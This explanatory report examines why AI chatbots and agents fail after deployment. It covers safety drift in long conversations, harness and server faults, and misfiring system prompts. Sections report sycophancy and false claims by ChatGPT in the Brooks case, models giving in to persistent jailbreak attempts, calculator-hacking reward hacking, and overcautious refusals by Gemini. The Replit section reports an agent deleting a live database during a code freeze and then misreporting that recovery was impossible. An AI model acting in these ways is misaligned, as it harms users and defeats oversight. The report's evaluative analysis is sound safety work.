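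In a second post under the same title, Microsoft announced a limit of five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. It reported that most users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Test conversations that matched this traffic would therefore have included only about one in a hundred that long. After five turns the user had to start a new topic, and Search Engine Land quotes Microsoft's advice to clear the old context at the end of each session so the model would not get confused.

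The session limit makes sense only as a remedy for drift. If the failure rate were constant, 50 questions would produce as many failures on average in ten sessions of five as in one long session. Microsoft evidently believed that the model got worse within a session, but it did not publish failure rates for early and late questions, so outsiders could not check how much worse it got.

Users asked for longer chats, and Microsoft soon raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day. Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) reports that by 25 March the limits had reached 20 turns per session and 200 per day. A session could then run past the 15 questions at which the trouble had started. Microsoft may have fixed the model by then or decided that the remaining risk was acceptable.

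### OpenAI's admission and the Raine and Brooks cases

OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that, as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT may correctly give the number of a suicide hotline when a user first mentions wanting to die, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

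OpenAI's statement describes drift in the strict sense, because the same model handles an early message well and a later one badly. OpenAI did not say how long a conversation must be for this to happen, or how often it does. ChatGPT also had a second layer of protection, classifiers that check replies and block those that break the rules. OpenAI acknowledged that these had let through some content they should have blocked, usually because they rated it as less severe than it was. Both layers could therefore fail in a long conversation.

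The statement came as the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. According to the press report *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*, the lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with him, six times as often as he did. Even if the count is right, it doesn't show whether the model drifted, because it doesn't indicate when the mentions came and would include any replies that urged him to call a crisis line. To establish drift, someone would have to sort the replies by date and by whether they were safe.

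The case of Allan Brooks, a father in Toronto with no history of mental illness, is better documented. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues write in a summary for psychiatrists that he began by discussing thought experiments with ChatGPT and came to believe he had found a mathematical formula that would change the world. He repeatedly asked whether the discovery was real, and ChatGPT assured him more than fifty times that it was. Nolan (2025), in *“AI妄想症”正在蔓延,聊天机器人开始忽悠用户* (Fortune's Chinese edition), puts the conversation at a million words and 300 hours. The press report *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* dates it to 21 days in May, an average of about 14 hours a day.

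Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, obtained the full transcript and published an analysis of it in October 2025. He found that ChatGPT had also falsely told Brooks several times that it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI. A user who believed this could reasonably have thought that someone there was looking into the matter.

The Brooks case has at least two possible explanations. The model may have been too agreeable from the start and so reassured Brooks each of the fifty times he asked, or it may have become more agreeable as the conversation grew. The conversation took place only weeks after OpenAI had withdrawn its flattering update, and the company later conceded that GPT-4o had in rare cases failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

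Brooks finally broke free with the help of Google's chatbot, Gemini. Gemini may have judged his claims better because it had not taken part in the previous three weeks, but it was also a different model. Putting the claims to ChatGPT in a new conversation would have better tested whether the history was to blame. Cases like his are also a poor guide to how common the problem is. TIME notes that so-called AI psychosis has no formal diagnosis and that data on it are scarce.

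### Why behaviour might change as a conversation grows

The network does not change during a conversation. Before each reply, the model receives the text of the conversation so far, including the system prompt and its own earlier replies, and predicts what should come next. If its behaviour drifts, the growing text must be the cause.

One possible cause is that early instructions lose influence as the conversation grows. When a model predicts the next word, it gives a weight to each earlier piece of text, and the weights add up to 1. Instructions of 500 words make up half of a 1,000-word text but only 2.5% of a 20,000-word text, so the weight is spread over far more material. A model can still give the instructions more weight than their length would suggest, so their influence need not fall in proportion. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, review earlier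 work in which researchers found that models departed from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation, and suspected this cause. It explains the loss of an assigned role or format quite well, but it is less convincing for the failures that OpenAI described, because a model learns most of its safety habits in training rather than from instructions at the start of the conversation.

A model may also imitate its own earlier replies. If an assistant has already agreed to round up four of a user's expense claims, the most natural continuation of the text is for it to round up the fifth. It might have objected to the same request at the start of the conversation. On this account, an early lapse matters a great deal because each concession makes the next more likely.

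Users also change over a conversation. They become more trusting, upset or insistent, and the model may simply be reacting to what they write, as Bing did when it copied their tone. In that case, the model would have failed on a late message even if that message had come first. A single-prompt test could have found the fault if the tester had thought to write such a message.

Each cause has a different remedy. Repeating the instructions should help if their influence has faded, and starting a new conversation should help if the model is copying its own mistakes. If the trouble comes from what the user has just written, neither will help much, and the developer needs to train the model better on messages of that kind.

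### Experiments in which behaviour drifted

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured drift using a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it writes. They asked three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a pirate and a ghost, and averaged the activations for each character. They then subtracted the average over all characters from the average for the model's ordinary behaviour, which gave a direction, v, that points from playing a character towards being an ordinary assistant. If h is the activation during a reply, ⟨h, v⟩ measures how close the reply is to the ordinary assistant.

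The researchers then had another model play the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. In coding and writing, the models stayed close to the ordinary assistant throughout. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, they moved far from it. The pattern held for all three models tested, whichever of three models played the user. A developer who tested long conversations only about software would have found almost no drift.

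The team also found that the content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position at each turn, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. So the model's position depended mostly on what the user had just written, and much less on its previous position. This favours the user's escalation as the main cause, at least over 15 turns. It doesn't rule out the other causes, because the user's latest message depends on what the model wrote earlier.

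A model can move away from the ordinary assistant without doing harm, for example by playing a kindly ghost. To test whether this movement is linked to harmful answers, the researchers gave a model one of the 275 roles in the first turn and asked one of 440 harmful questions in the second. The model gave harmful answers more often when its first reply was further from the ordinary assistant, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation, and the particular role mattered too. The angel and the demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

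That experiment used role instructions, not long conversations, to move the models. Evidence that drift in ordinary conversation leads to harm comes from a few case studies. In one, a simulated user developed a theory about AI consciousness and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen hedged at first but later told the user, "You're not losing touch with reality." In another, Llama came to endorse a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind.

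When the researchers replayed these conversations, they kept each activation h from falling below a typical level τ along the assistant direction v by replacing h with h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0). This adds back any shortfall and otherwise changes nothing. The models then gave more measured replies. On separate prompts that tried to make the models misbehave by giving them a role, the same method cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of ability. This is fairly good evidence that a model's position along v affects its behaviour, but none of the three models tested was a leading one in January 2026, and no real users took part.

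In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (June 2026), Ko and Geiping had models debate 20 controversial topics with one another for 20 turns, with no human taking part. They converted every reply into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. Debates between two copies of the same model began in much the same region for every model, but each model ended in a region of its own, whatever the topic. For every model, the distance to the nearest other model's endings was 1.5 to 4.1 times the spread of its own endings. The endings were similar when the researchers repeated some debates and when they dropped the instruction to argue for or against.

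When two different models talked, each became more like the other, but not equally. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, which picked up habits such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. Ko and Geiping also cite Anthropic's 2025 observation that when two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely, more than 90% of the conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's tendencies, so small biases grow with every turn.

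These results support the idea that a model's own output can steer it, and they show that where it drifts depends on the model. A developer could therefore infer little about one model from a test that found no drift in another. Conversations with people should settle into a pattern less readily, because people usually bring in new subjects and objections. The results apply most closely to conversations in which the user mostly agrees and asks the model to continue.

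The longest safety tests come from *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, September 2026). They gave three open models two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the request. A separate program, Llama Guard 4, labelled each reply as safe or unsafe. For short conversations, Salmani and Lewis generated two alternatives at every step and followed all 2,048 resulting paths, repeating this ten times for each model and request. For long ones, they followed 2,500 single paths for each model and request, up to the model's 51st reply.

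| Model | Request | Safe at 1st reply | Safe at 6th reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

These rates are per reply, so the decline cannot come from long conversations giving the models more chances to fail. On the weapons request, a test that stopped after the first reply would have given all three models a perfect score. After about the 15th to 20th reply, Llama Guard classified at least half of the simulated user's messages as safe, yet the model's replies kept getting worse, so the user did not simply become more aggressive. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier concessions, which remain in the text, made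 further ones more likely. They add that the pattern doesn't prove this, because an innocent-looking message can still pursue a harmful goal.

Salmani and Lewis measured whether a model gave in to one repeated demand. Lu and colleagues, who found that the latest message matters most, measured the character that a model was playing, over at most 15 turns. The two findings seem to conflict, but a model could keep its ordinary tone and still give in.

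The tests used only two harmful requests, which cannot represent all of them, and a user designed to be more persistent than most people. Salmani and Lewis did not check the labels against human judgement, and they acknowledge that a hostile conversation may influence the program that labels the replies. They also had no comparison group in which the user chatted harmlessly for 50 turns before making the request, so they do not attribute the decline to length alone.

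### Evidence that drift levels off or reverses

The decline in Salmani and Lewis's figures slows a great deal. On the medical request, the share of Llama-3.2-3B's replies that were safe fell from 100% to 43% over five further replies. This fall would be explained if about 16% of the remaining safe conversations turned unsafe at each step and stayed unsafe. At that rate, almost no replies would have been safe by the 51st, but 22% still were. Either the conversations that stay safe under early pressure are harder to turn unsafe, or the model sometimes recovers.

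Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that levelling off is the normal pattern. They compared smaller open models with GPT-4.1, which served as a reference that keeps to the goal. At each turn, both models give a probability to every possible next word. If q holds the smaller model's probabilities and p the reference's, the gap between them is

D = Σ q(y) log[q(y)/p(y)]

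where the sum runs over the possible words y, and D is zero when the two agree exactly. The researchers measured D while the models played customers with a goal in simulated shopping and airline conversations, and also while users asked them to break rules about format.

In runs of about eight to ten turns, the gap fluctuated around a steady level. To estimate this level, Dongre and colleagues fitted the change in the gap D from one turn to the next as a + bD. If b is negative, the gap tends to shrink when it is above −a/b and grow when it is below, so −a/b is the estimated level. For Llama-3.1-8B the estimate was 20.4, and it fell to 17.6 when the researchers restated the goal at the fourth and seventh turns.

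This is evidence that a model does not have to get worse without limit, but it is weaker than it looks. Random variation alone produces a negative b, because an unusually high reading is usually followed by a lower one, even when the underlying level is slowly rising. Ten turns are also few compared with Brooks's three weeks. Most importantly, a steady level can still be bad. In the format task, the gap for the two Llama models settled at more than 20 times GPT-4.1's. The measure is also how far a model's wording is from another model's, so it does not show whether either model behaved safely.

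*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) found that models playing a role became safer as a dialogue went on. The researchers gave seven models the roles of fictional characters, such as the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, and generated dialogues of more than 100 rounds. They cut each dialogue at ten points and asked the model the same test questions after each cut, so that only the history differed. At the start, models with a role were more willing to answer harmful questions than the same models without one. As the dialogue grew, they refused more of these questions and behaved more like the same models without a role.

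The models still drifted, but towards their trained defaults. They also matched their characters less and less in knowledge, style and personality, well before the dialogues reached the models' length limits. This is consistent with the view that early instructions lose influence. That loss makes a model safer if the instruction was to play a villain, but would make it more dangerous if the instruction was to send anyone who mentions chest pain to a doctor.

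The dialogues consisted of either interview questions to the character or ordinary requests, such as recipes and travel plans, and neither type put the model under pressure. After 100 rounds, the models were no more willing to help with harmful requests than at the start, whereas 50 rounds of insistence made Salmani and Lewis's models much more willing. The two studies used different models, but the comparison suggests that a conversation's content matters more than its length. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also measured the quality of the models' answers to general instructions. In dialogues made up of ordinary requests, this quality first rose and then fell, both with and without a role.

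Newer models still drift. Leins and colleagues had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play students with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in 1,200 simulated conversations of 28 messages. Four judge models rated the students' symptoms after every four messages. Repeating the full description of the student cut the rate of drift by 35% to 38%, and a short reminder cut it by 22% to 27%. The most successful method cut it by 87% by having another model write a correction based on which symptoms had become too weak or too strong. That model saw ratings from the same questionnaire that the researchers used to measure success, so the 87% figure probably overstates the method's benefit. No method eliminated the drift, which suggests that fading instructions are not its only cause.

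OpenAI's forecasting work also suggests that drift may not have a large effect on overall failure rates. In the company's deployment simulation, having the new model write several turns instead of one did not improve the forecasts. If the effect were large, one would expect the extra turns to help. However, a real conversation already contains the history the user and the earlier model built up, so one more reply may capture much of the effect. Very long conversations are also so rare that a developer could forecast the overall rate well while badly underestimating the rate for the few people who have them.

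### What OpenAI changed by May 2026

After its admission in August 2025, OpenAI worked on long conversations in several ways. It announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In October 2025, OpenAI reported on a new test of long conversations, based on real situations and selected because models were likely to fail on them. It estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" on this test.

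OpenAI did not specify whether that figure applies to whole conversations or to single replies. If it applies to conversations, one difficult conversation in twenty fails. If it applies to replies, and failures are independent, a conversation with 20 difficult replies has only a 36% chance of having no failures.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (14 May 2026) describes two further changes. The company trained the model to notice warning signs that build up gradually. Someone who has written for an hour about feeling worthless and then asks how many tablets are in a standard packet should get a different answer from someone who is packing for a holiday. OpenAI also introduced safety summaries, short factual notes that a separate model writes about earlier conversations. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern,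 and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. The summaries help when a user shows warning signs in one chat and then opens a new one, which a test of long conversations would miss.

In OpenAI's internal tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, improved by 39% and 52% respectively. OpenAI did not publish the rates before and after, so the size of the gain is unclear. A 50% improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 30% to 45%, which would reduce failures by about a fifth, or from 60% to 90%, which would reduce them by three-quarters.

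If the rate of safe responses rose by half, it began at two-thirds or lower, because a rate cannot exceed 100%. If OpenAI meant 50 percentage points, the rate began at half or lower. Either way, at least a third of the earlier responses in the suicide and self-harm test were not the intended safe ones. This does not contradict the 95% reported in October, because the May test was presumably harder, with conversations in which earlier messages changed the meaning of a later request. But the October test had left a serious weakness undetected.

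Scores like these are good for comparing two versions of a model on the same difficult cases. In the October 2025 update, the offline tests and the estimates from real traffic at least moved in the same direction. The scores cannot measure how many real users received a safe answer, because OpenAI wrote the test conversations to imitate high-risk situations and did not report a matching rate from actual use. Outsiders have not repeated the tests.

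OpenAI also checked the safety summaries for side effects. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, graders gave them an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a false note about a user's state of mind could affect later conversations. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with the summaries and those written without them. The changes cover only self-harm and harm to others, so a man who spends three weeks convinced that he has made a mathematical discovery would probably not trigger them.

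## Interactions with system prompts, tools and product code

A change to the harness, the product code around a model, can make the same model behave worse. A fault may also appear only when two parts of the harness are combined, so engineers who test each part separately find nothing wrong.

A pharmacy's app might have one setting that puts safety warnings at the end of each answer, so that customers see the advice first, and another that cuts long answers to 80 words to fit a phone screen. Each setting works well alone. With both on, a customer who asks about a painkiller would see the dose but not the warning, because the app would cut it off.

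A product with 20 on/off settings has 2^20, or 1,048,576, combinations, and testing them all at one minute each would take about two years. Testing pairs of settings is much faster. There are only 190 pairs, and each test covers many of them at once, so eight well-chosen combinations are enough for every pair to occur in all four of its on/off states. This works well for ordinary software, where a faulty pair usually fails every time. With a language model, a faulty pair may only make bad replies a little more common, so each of the eight tests needs hundreds or thousands of replies. Testing pairs can also miss some faults that need three settings at once, and 20 settings form 1,140 groups of three.

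### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming tool, in which Claude reads a user's files, edits them and runs commands. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude had become less capable. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the product in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April. The API was unaffected, so testing the same models through it would not have shown the decline.

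The earliest change was to effort, a setting that controls how long the model reasons before it answers. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium, because at high effort Claude sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort had been much faster on most tasks and slightly less capable. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people kept the default, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.

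In this case the tests had detected the loss, but Anthropic misjudged how much it would matter. An average score can make a loss look smaller than it is for some users. Suppose medium effort doesn't affect nine tasks in ten, but cuts the success rate on the tenth, a hard one, from 60% to 40%. The average falls by only two points, but a programmer who mostly gives Claude hard problems could lose up to a third of her successes. This is one possible explanation of the complaints, though users may also have been impatient with a visible change.

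The caching bug was a coding mistake. Before each reply, Claude normally receives its own earlier reasoning, which records why it made each edit. Processing a long conversation again for every reply is slow and expensive, so Anthropic temporarily keeps a processed copy (prompt caching). It discards the copy after a period of inactivity, and the user's next message then requires processing everything again. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), an engineer on the Claude Code team gave the extreme example of a session with 900,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, in which a single message after an hour's break could use up a significant part of the user's allowance.

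On 26 March Anthropic tried to reduce the cost of breaks in a session. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, but it kept deleting reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session.

Suppose a programmer goes to lunch while Claude is repairing a payment form. When she returns, the program deletes Claude's old reasoning, as Anthropic intended, and Claude works out again that the form rounds prices too early. But at the next turn the program deletes all but the most recent block of reasoning, so Claude still has its edits but not the reasons for them. If she sends a message while Claude is using a tool, the program treats that as a new turn and deletes reasoning from the task in progress. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The deletions also stopped the cache from working properly, which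 Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

The product was removing text that the model needed, so better training on long conversations would not have fixed the problem. To a user, it would have looked like drift, because Claude got worse as the session went on.

The faulty code passed human and automated code reviews, unit and end-to-end tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. One reason is that the bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which few tests would include. Two unrelated changes also hid it. One was an internal experiment with message queues. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April.

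Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the changes that had introduced the bug. With Claude Opus 4.7 and access to all the relevant code, the reviewer found the bug, but with Opus 4.6 it did not. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one bug, which the company already knew about, and a reviewer is useful only if it doesn't also raise many false alarms.

### The length limit and ablation

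Opus 4.7 tended to write more than the model before it, so Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt. The line limited Claude to 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality, and Anthropic released the line with the new model on 16 April. It then ran broader evaluations as part of its investigation. One showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

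Anthropic found the drop by ablation, which means removing one part of a system to measure its effect. Engineers run the evaluations with the full prompt, delete one line, run them again, and restore the line before deleting the next. If the score rises when a line is missing, that line was probably lowering it.

By the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting a fall from 70% to 67% of tasks solved takes about 3,800 tasks for each version. A test with 500 tasks for each would detect it only about one time in six. Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the number needed, because some tasks are easy or impossible for both. The choice of tasks also matters, because a limit on what Claude writes between uses of tools will do little harm to a short repair but may do much more harm to a task in which Claude uses that text to plan.

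Anthropic did not say how many evaluations it ran in the investigation, so the drop could be a false alarm, although that is less likely because it appeared in both models. The 3% comes from a single evaluation, so it is still unclear how much the line hurt ordinary work.

Deleting lines from a system prompt one at a time to measure their effects can give the wrong answer. If two lines both ask for short replies, deleting either one leaves the other in force, so the score barely changes and an engineer would wrongly conclude that both are harmless. This is a concern because Anthropic found that the length limit hurt coding in combination with other changes to the prompt. A 50-line prompt needs 50 single deletions, but deleting every pair would take another 1,225 runs of the whole set of evaluations.

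### Why the complaints were hard to interpret

The lower effort setting lasted from 4 March to 7 April, the caching bug from 26 March to 10 April and the length limit from 16 to 20 April. Each affected different users. Someone whose sessions were still losing their reasoning to the caching bug on 8 April might have noticed no improvement when high effort was restored, and concluded that effort had not been the problem. Together the faults looked like a broad but inconsistent decline, which Anthropic did not at first reproduce in its evaluations or its own use of the product.

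InfoQ describes an independent audit in which Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had become more likely to edit code before studying it, and that its reasoning had become shallower. These findings fit lower effort and lost reasoning well, although Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her report. Other users said that Claude Code passes some subtasks to the cheaper Haiku model more often than they expected, a problem Anthropic did not address. If so, someone who chooses a strong model gets a mixture of models, and tests of the strong model alone don't show how that mixture performs. One user pointed out that a person at the keyboard will notice poor work and correct it, but an automated process may carry the mistake through several more tasks before anyone notices.

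Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version of Claude Code. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever the system prompt changes, to continue the ablations, and to gradually release any change that might reduce capability, after a trial period. The wider evaluations directly address the length limit. Using the public version does less to address the caching bug, which stayed hidden in most command-line sessions of that version too. Gradual release would help with that bug if the first users leave their sessions idle and the company can tell their complaints from the usual ones.

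### Faults in the servers

The same model can also give different answers depending on the machines that run it. Anthropic serves Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and aims for the same quality on all of them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that lowered the quality of responses for some users in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Models affected | Period | Effect |
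|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August, with repairs complete by 18 September | Worse replies, for 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour |
| Wrong probabilities for some words | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September at the latest | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, obvious errors in code |
| Most probable word sometimes dropped | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Late August to 12 September at the latest | Unpredictable poor choices of words |

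In the routing fault, ordinary requests went to servers Anthropic had configured for a new version of Sonnet 4 that could handle much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests there. About 30% of people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. A user's later messages tended to go to the same server, so some people had a run of bad replies while others noticed nothing.

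The dropped-word fault is a good example of an interaction. A model writes each word by choosing among the likeliest candidates. In December 2024 Anthropic found that the Google chips sometimes dropped the most probable word, because steps of the calculation used different numerical precision and could rank different words highest. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a separate fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the likeliest words. The repair was sound and the approximate method had seemed to work for months, but together they produced wrong results.

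Even then, the fault was intermittent. It depended on how many requests the chips were processing together, which operations had run before, and whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, so an engineer who repeated a user's prompt and got a good answer could not rule out the fault.

Anthropic had checked the changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, speed measurements and an initial release to a small group. It concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that they missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, if Claude writes a stray character into a program, it may see an error when it runs the program, correct the mistake and pass the test, but a user who asked for a single paragraph would see the stray character.

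The problem was also harder to detect because it affected few requests. If the wrong server raised the rate of failed tasks from 20% to 40%, then with 0.8% of requests affected, the overall rate would rise only to 20.16%, a change too small for a benchmark of ordinary size to detect. In the worst hour the rate would have reached 23.2%, but only a test running on the live servers at that time could have measured it. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not sent in as feedback.

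The company responded by building evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones and adding a check for unexpected characters. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve the public. This should catch server faults much sooner, but it would not necessarily have caught the Claude Code faults of 2026, because those were in the program that prepares requests.

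### Instructions that misfire

xAI's chatbot Grok, which replies to posts on the social network X, went wrong twice in 2025 because of a few lines in its system prompt. On 14 May someone made an unauthorised change directing it to give a specific response on a political topic, and Grok began to raise claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI admitted, in a statement that VentureBeat printed, that the change had bypassed its review process. On 7 July an update to other code brought back outdated instructions for 16 hours, and Grok posted praise for Hitler. According to the xAI explanation in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), ablations traced this to lines that told Grok not to fear giving offence, to match the tone of the post and to be engaging. Under an extremist post, matching the tone produced more extremism.

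A well-meant rule can also do harm in situations its designers didn't consider. In February 2024 Google paused the creation of images of people in its chatbot, Gemini, three weeks after launching the feature. Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning did not allow for requests that should clearly not produce a range, such as those for a specific type of person or for people in a particular historical setting, and some of the images were inaccurate or offensive.

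Raghavan did not specify whether the tuning meant training, added instructions or both. Either way, a test of whether the rule worked would have been reassuring. For example, 200 pictures of people walking dogs would have shown a good range of people, as Google wanted. To find the failure, a tester would have had to ask for pictures that the rule should not affect.

It is easier to test that a chatbot follows an instruction than to test that it sets the instruction aside when it should. Suppose a library tells its chatbot to recommend a book in every reply. The library can easily check that it does, but the cases in which it shouldn't are open-ended, and include a parent asking what to do about a child who has gone missing in the building. ChatGPT's Nerdy personality prompt, which led to frequent mentions of goblins, had the same weakness on a smaller scale because it asked for playfulness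 without specifying where playfulness should stop.

Over time, the model behind Google's feature also became much more cautious than the company intended and refused some harmless requests. Tests of a rule against harmful images likewise need both requests the model should refuse and harmless ones that resemble them, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

### What a model does with its tools

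When a model has tools, a tester must check what it did as well as what it wrote. Williams and colleagues describe a behaviour they call calculator hacking, which first appeared with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. They class this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn its reward in training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

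Suppose a user asks how much more rain falls in Bergen than in Oslo. The model might recall a figure for each city, use the browser to subtract one from the other, and present the result as if it had looked the figures up. The answer could well be right, so a test that marks only final answers would pass it. But the user would trust it too much, because she would think it came from a current source. To detect this, a grader must compare the reply with a record of what the model did in the browser, and reading the model's reasoning also helps.

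Williams and colleagues knew of only one significant new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic across the GPT-5 models they studied, which was calculator hacking. It occurred in about 35 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, far more often than they had forecast.

Tools also bring new text into a conversation, and that text can change after testing. In July 2025 xAI explained that its Grok 4 model has no surname, so it searched the internet when users asked for one. These searches had picked up a viral meme in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler", according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2025). The meme came from the failure earlier that month, so a test of the same question in June would not have found it, even with the same model, prompt and search tool.

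Tests with realistic tools are difficult to build. An agent working on a company's software may use its tools hundreds of times in one task, and many of those uses depend on or change files, databases and network services outside the conversation. Recreating these systems exactly is often impractical, and letting an unreleased model act on the real ones would risk the harm that the test is meant to prevent, such as leaking private data. OpenAI has tried having another model imitate the tools' responses, which avoids that risk, but the test is then only as realistic as the imitation. Williams and colleagues also note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. A test environment in which every file exists and every service responds will therefore miss some of the most revealing situations.

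### The Replit database

Replit's AI agent builds software from a user's descriptions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a software business community, used it to build an app. On the ninth day he discovered that the agent had deleted the app's live database. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, the lost records covered 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

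Lemkin had declared a freeze, which barred the agent from changing anything without his permission. By SaaStr's own count, the agent received eleven separate warnings in capital letters. But these were only instructions in a conversation. The agent could still change the database, and Replit's system had no way to enforce a freeze. An instruction that a model follows 99.9% of the time may be good enough for controlling a report's style, but it is poor protection for the only copy of a customer list.

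The more serious design fault was that the app used one database for both development and live data. Developers often delete and rebuild test databases without harm, but on Replit the same command destroyed real records. A pre-release test of the agent on practice projects might have recorded such a deletion as ordinary work or a small mistake, because nobody would have lost anything. The danger of the action depended on what the product had connected to the agent.

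The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he did. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up the claim or lacked information about recovery. According to TechTarget, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that the agent had lacked access to the proper internal documents, which gives some support to the second explanation. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that he could recover.

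When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had panicked after getting empty results from the database. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model asked to explain a mistake produces a plausible explanation, and people who delete things by accident often say that they panicked. The deletion is much better established, because Masad confirmed publicly that the agent had deleted data from the live database.

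Replit's main fix was to the product. It began giving each app separate databases for development and live use, improved its system for restoring data, and started work on a mode in which the agent can discuss plans without changing anything. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database, while the published app uses the live one. The agent may still delete the wrong data, but it will normally be test data. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode amounts to a true freeze, since the agent can make changes again as soon as the user leaves it.

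### Agents that work for hours or days

An agent that works alone for a long time encounters more situations than one that answers a question and stops. An agent that keeps trying after it hits an obstacle also has more chances to do something unwanted than one that gives up. Its actions change the files and systems it works with, so it may end up in a state that no tester set up.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model that the company had trained for long tasks and made available to a limited number of its own staff. The model took kinds of unwanted actions that OpenAI's pre-release tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from these failures, trained the model further and added safeguards. It then restored limited access under continued monitoring.

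OpenAI had designed many safety controls to judge a single action at a time, but a long task can consist of steps that each look acceptable and together produce a result the user would never have approved. For example, an office assistant program told to free space on a shared drive might move old folders to an archive, shorten the period for which the archive keeps files, and later delete whatever has expired. Each step is ordinary housekeeping, but together they would delete the company's tax records. OpenAI therefore added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work until the user has looked at it.

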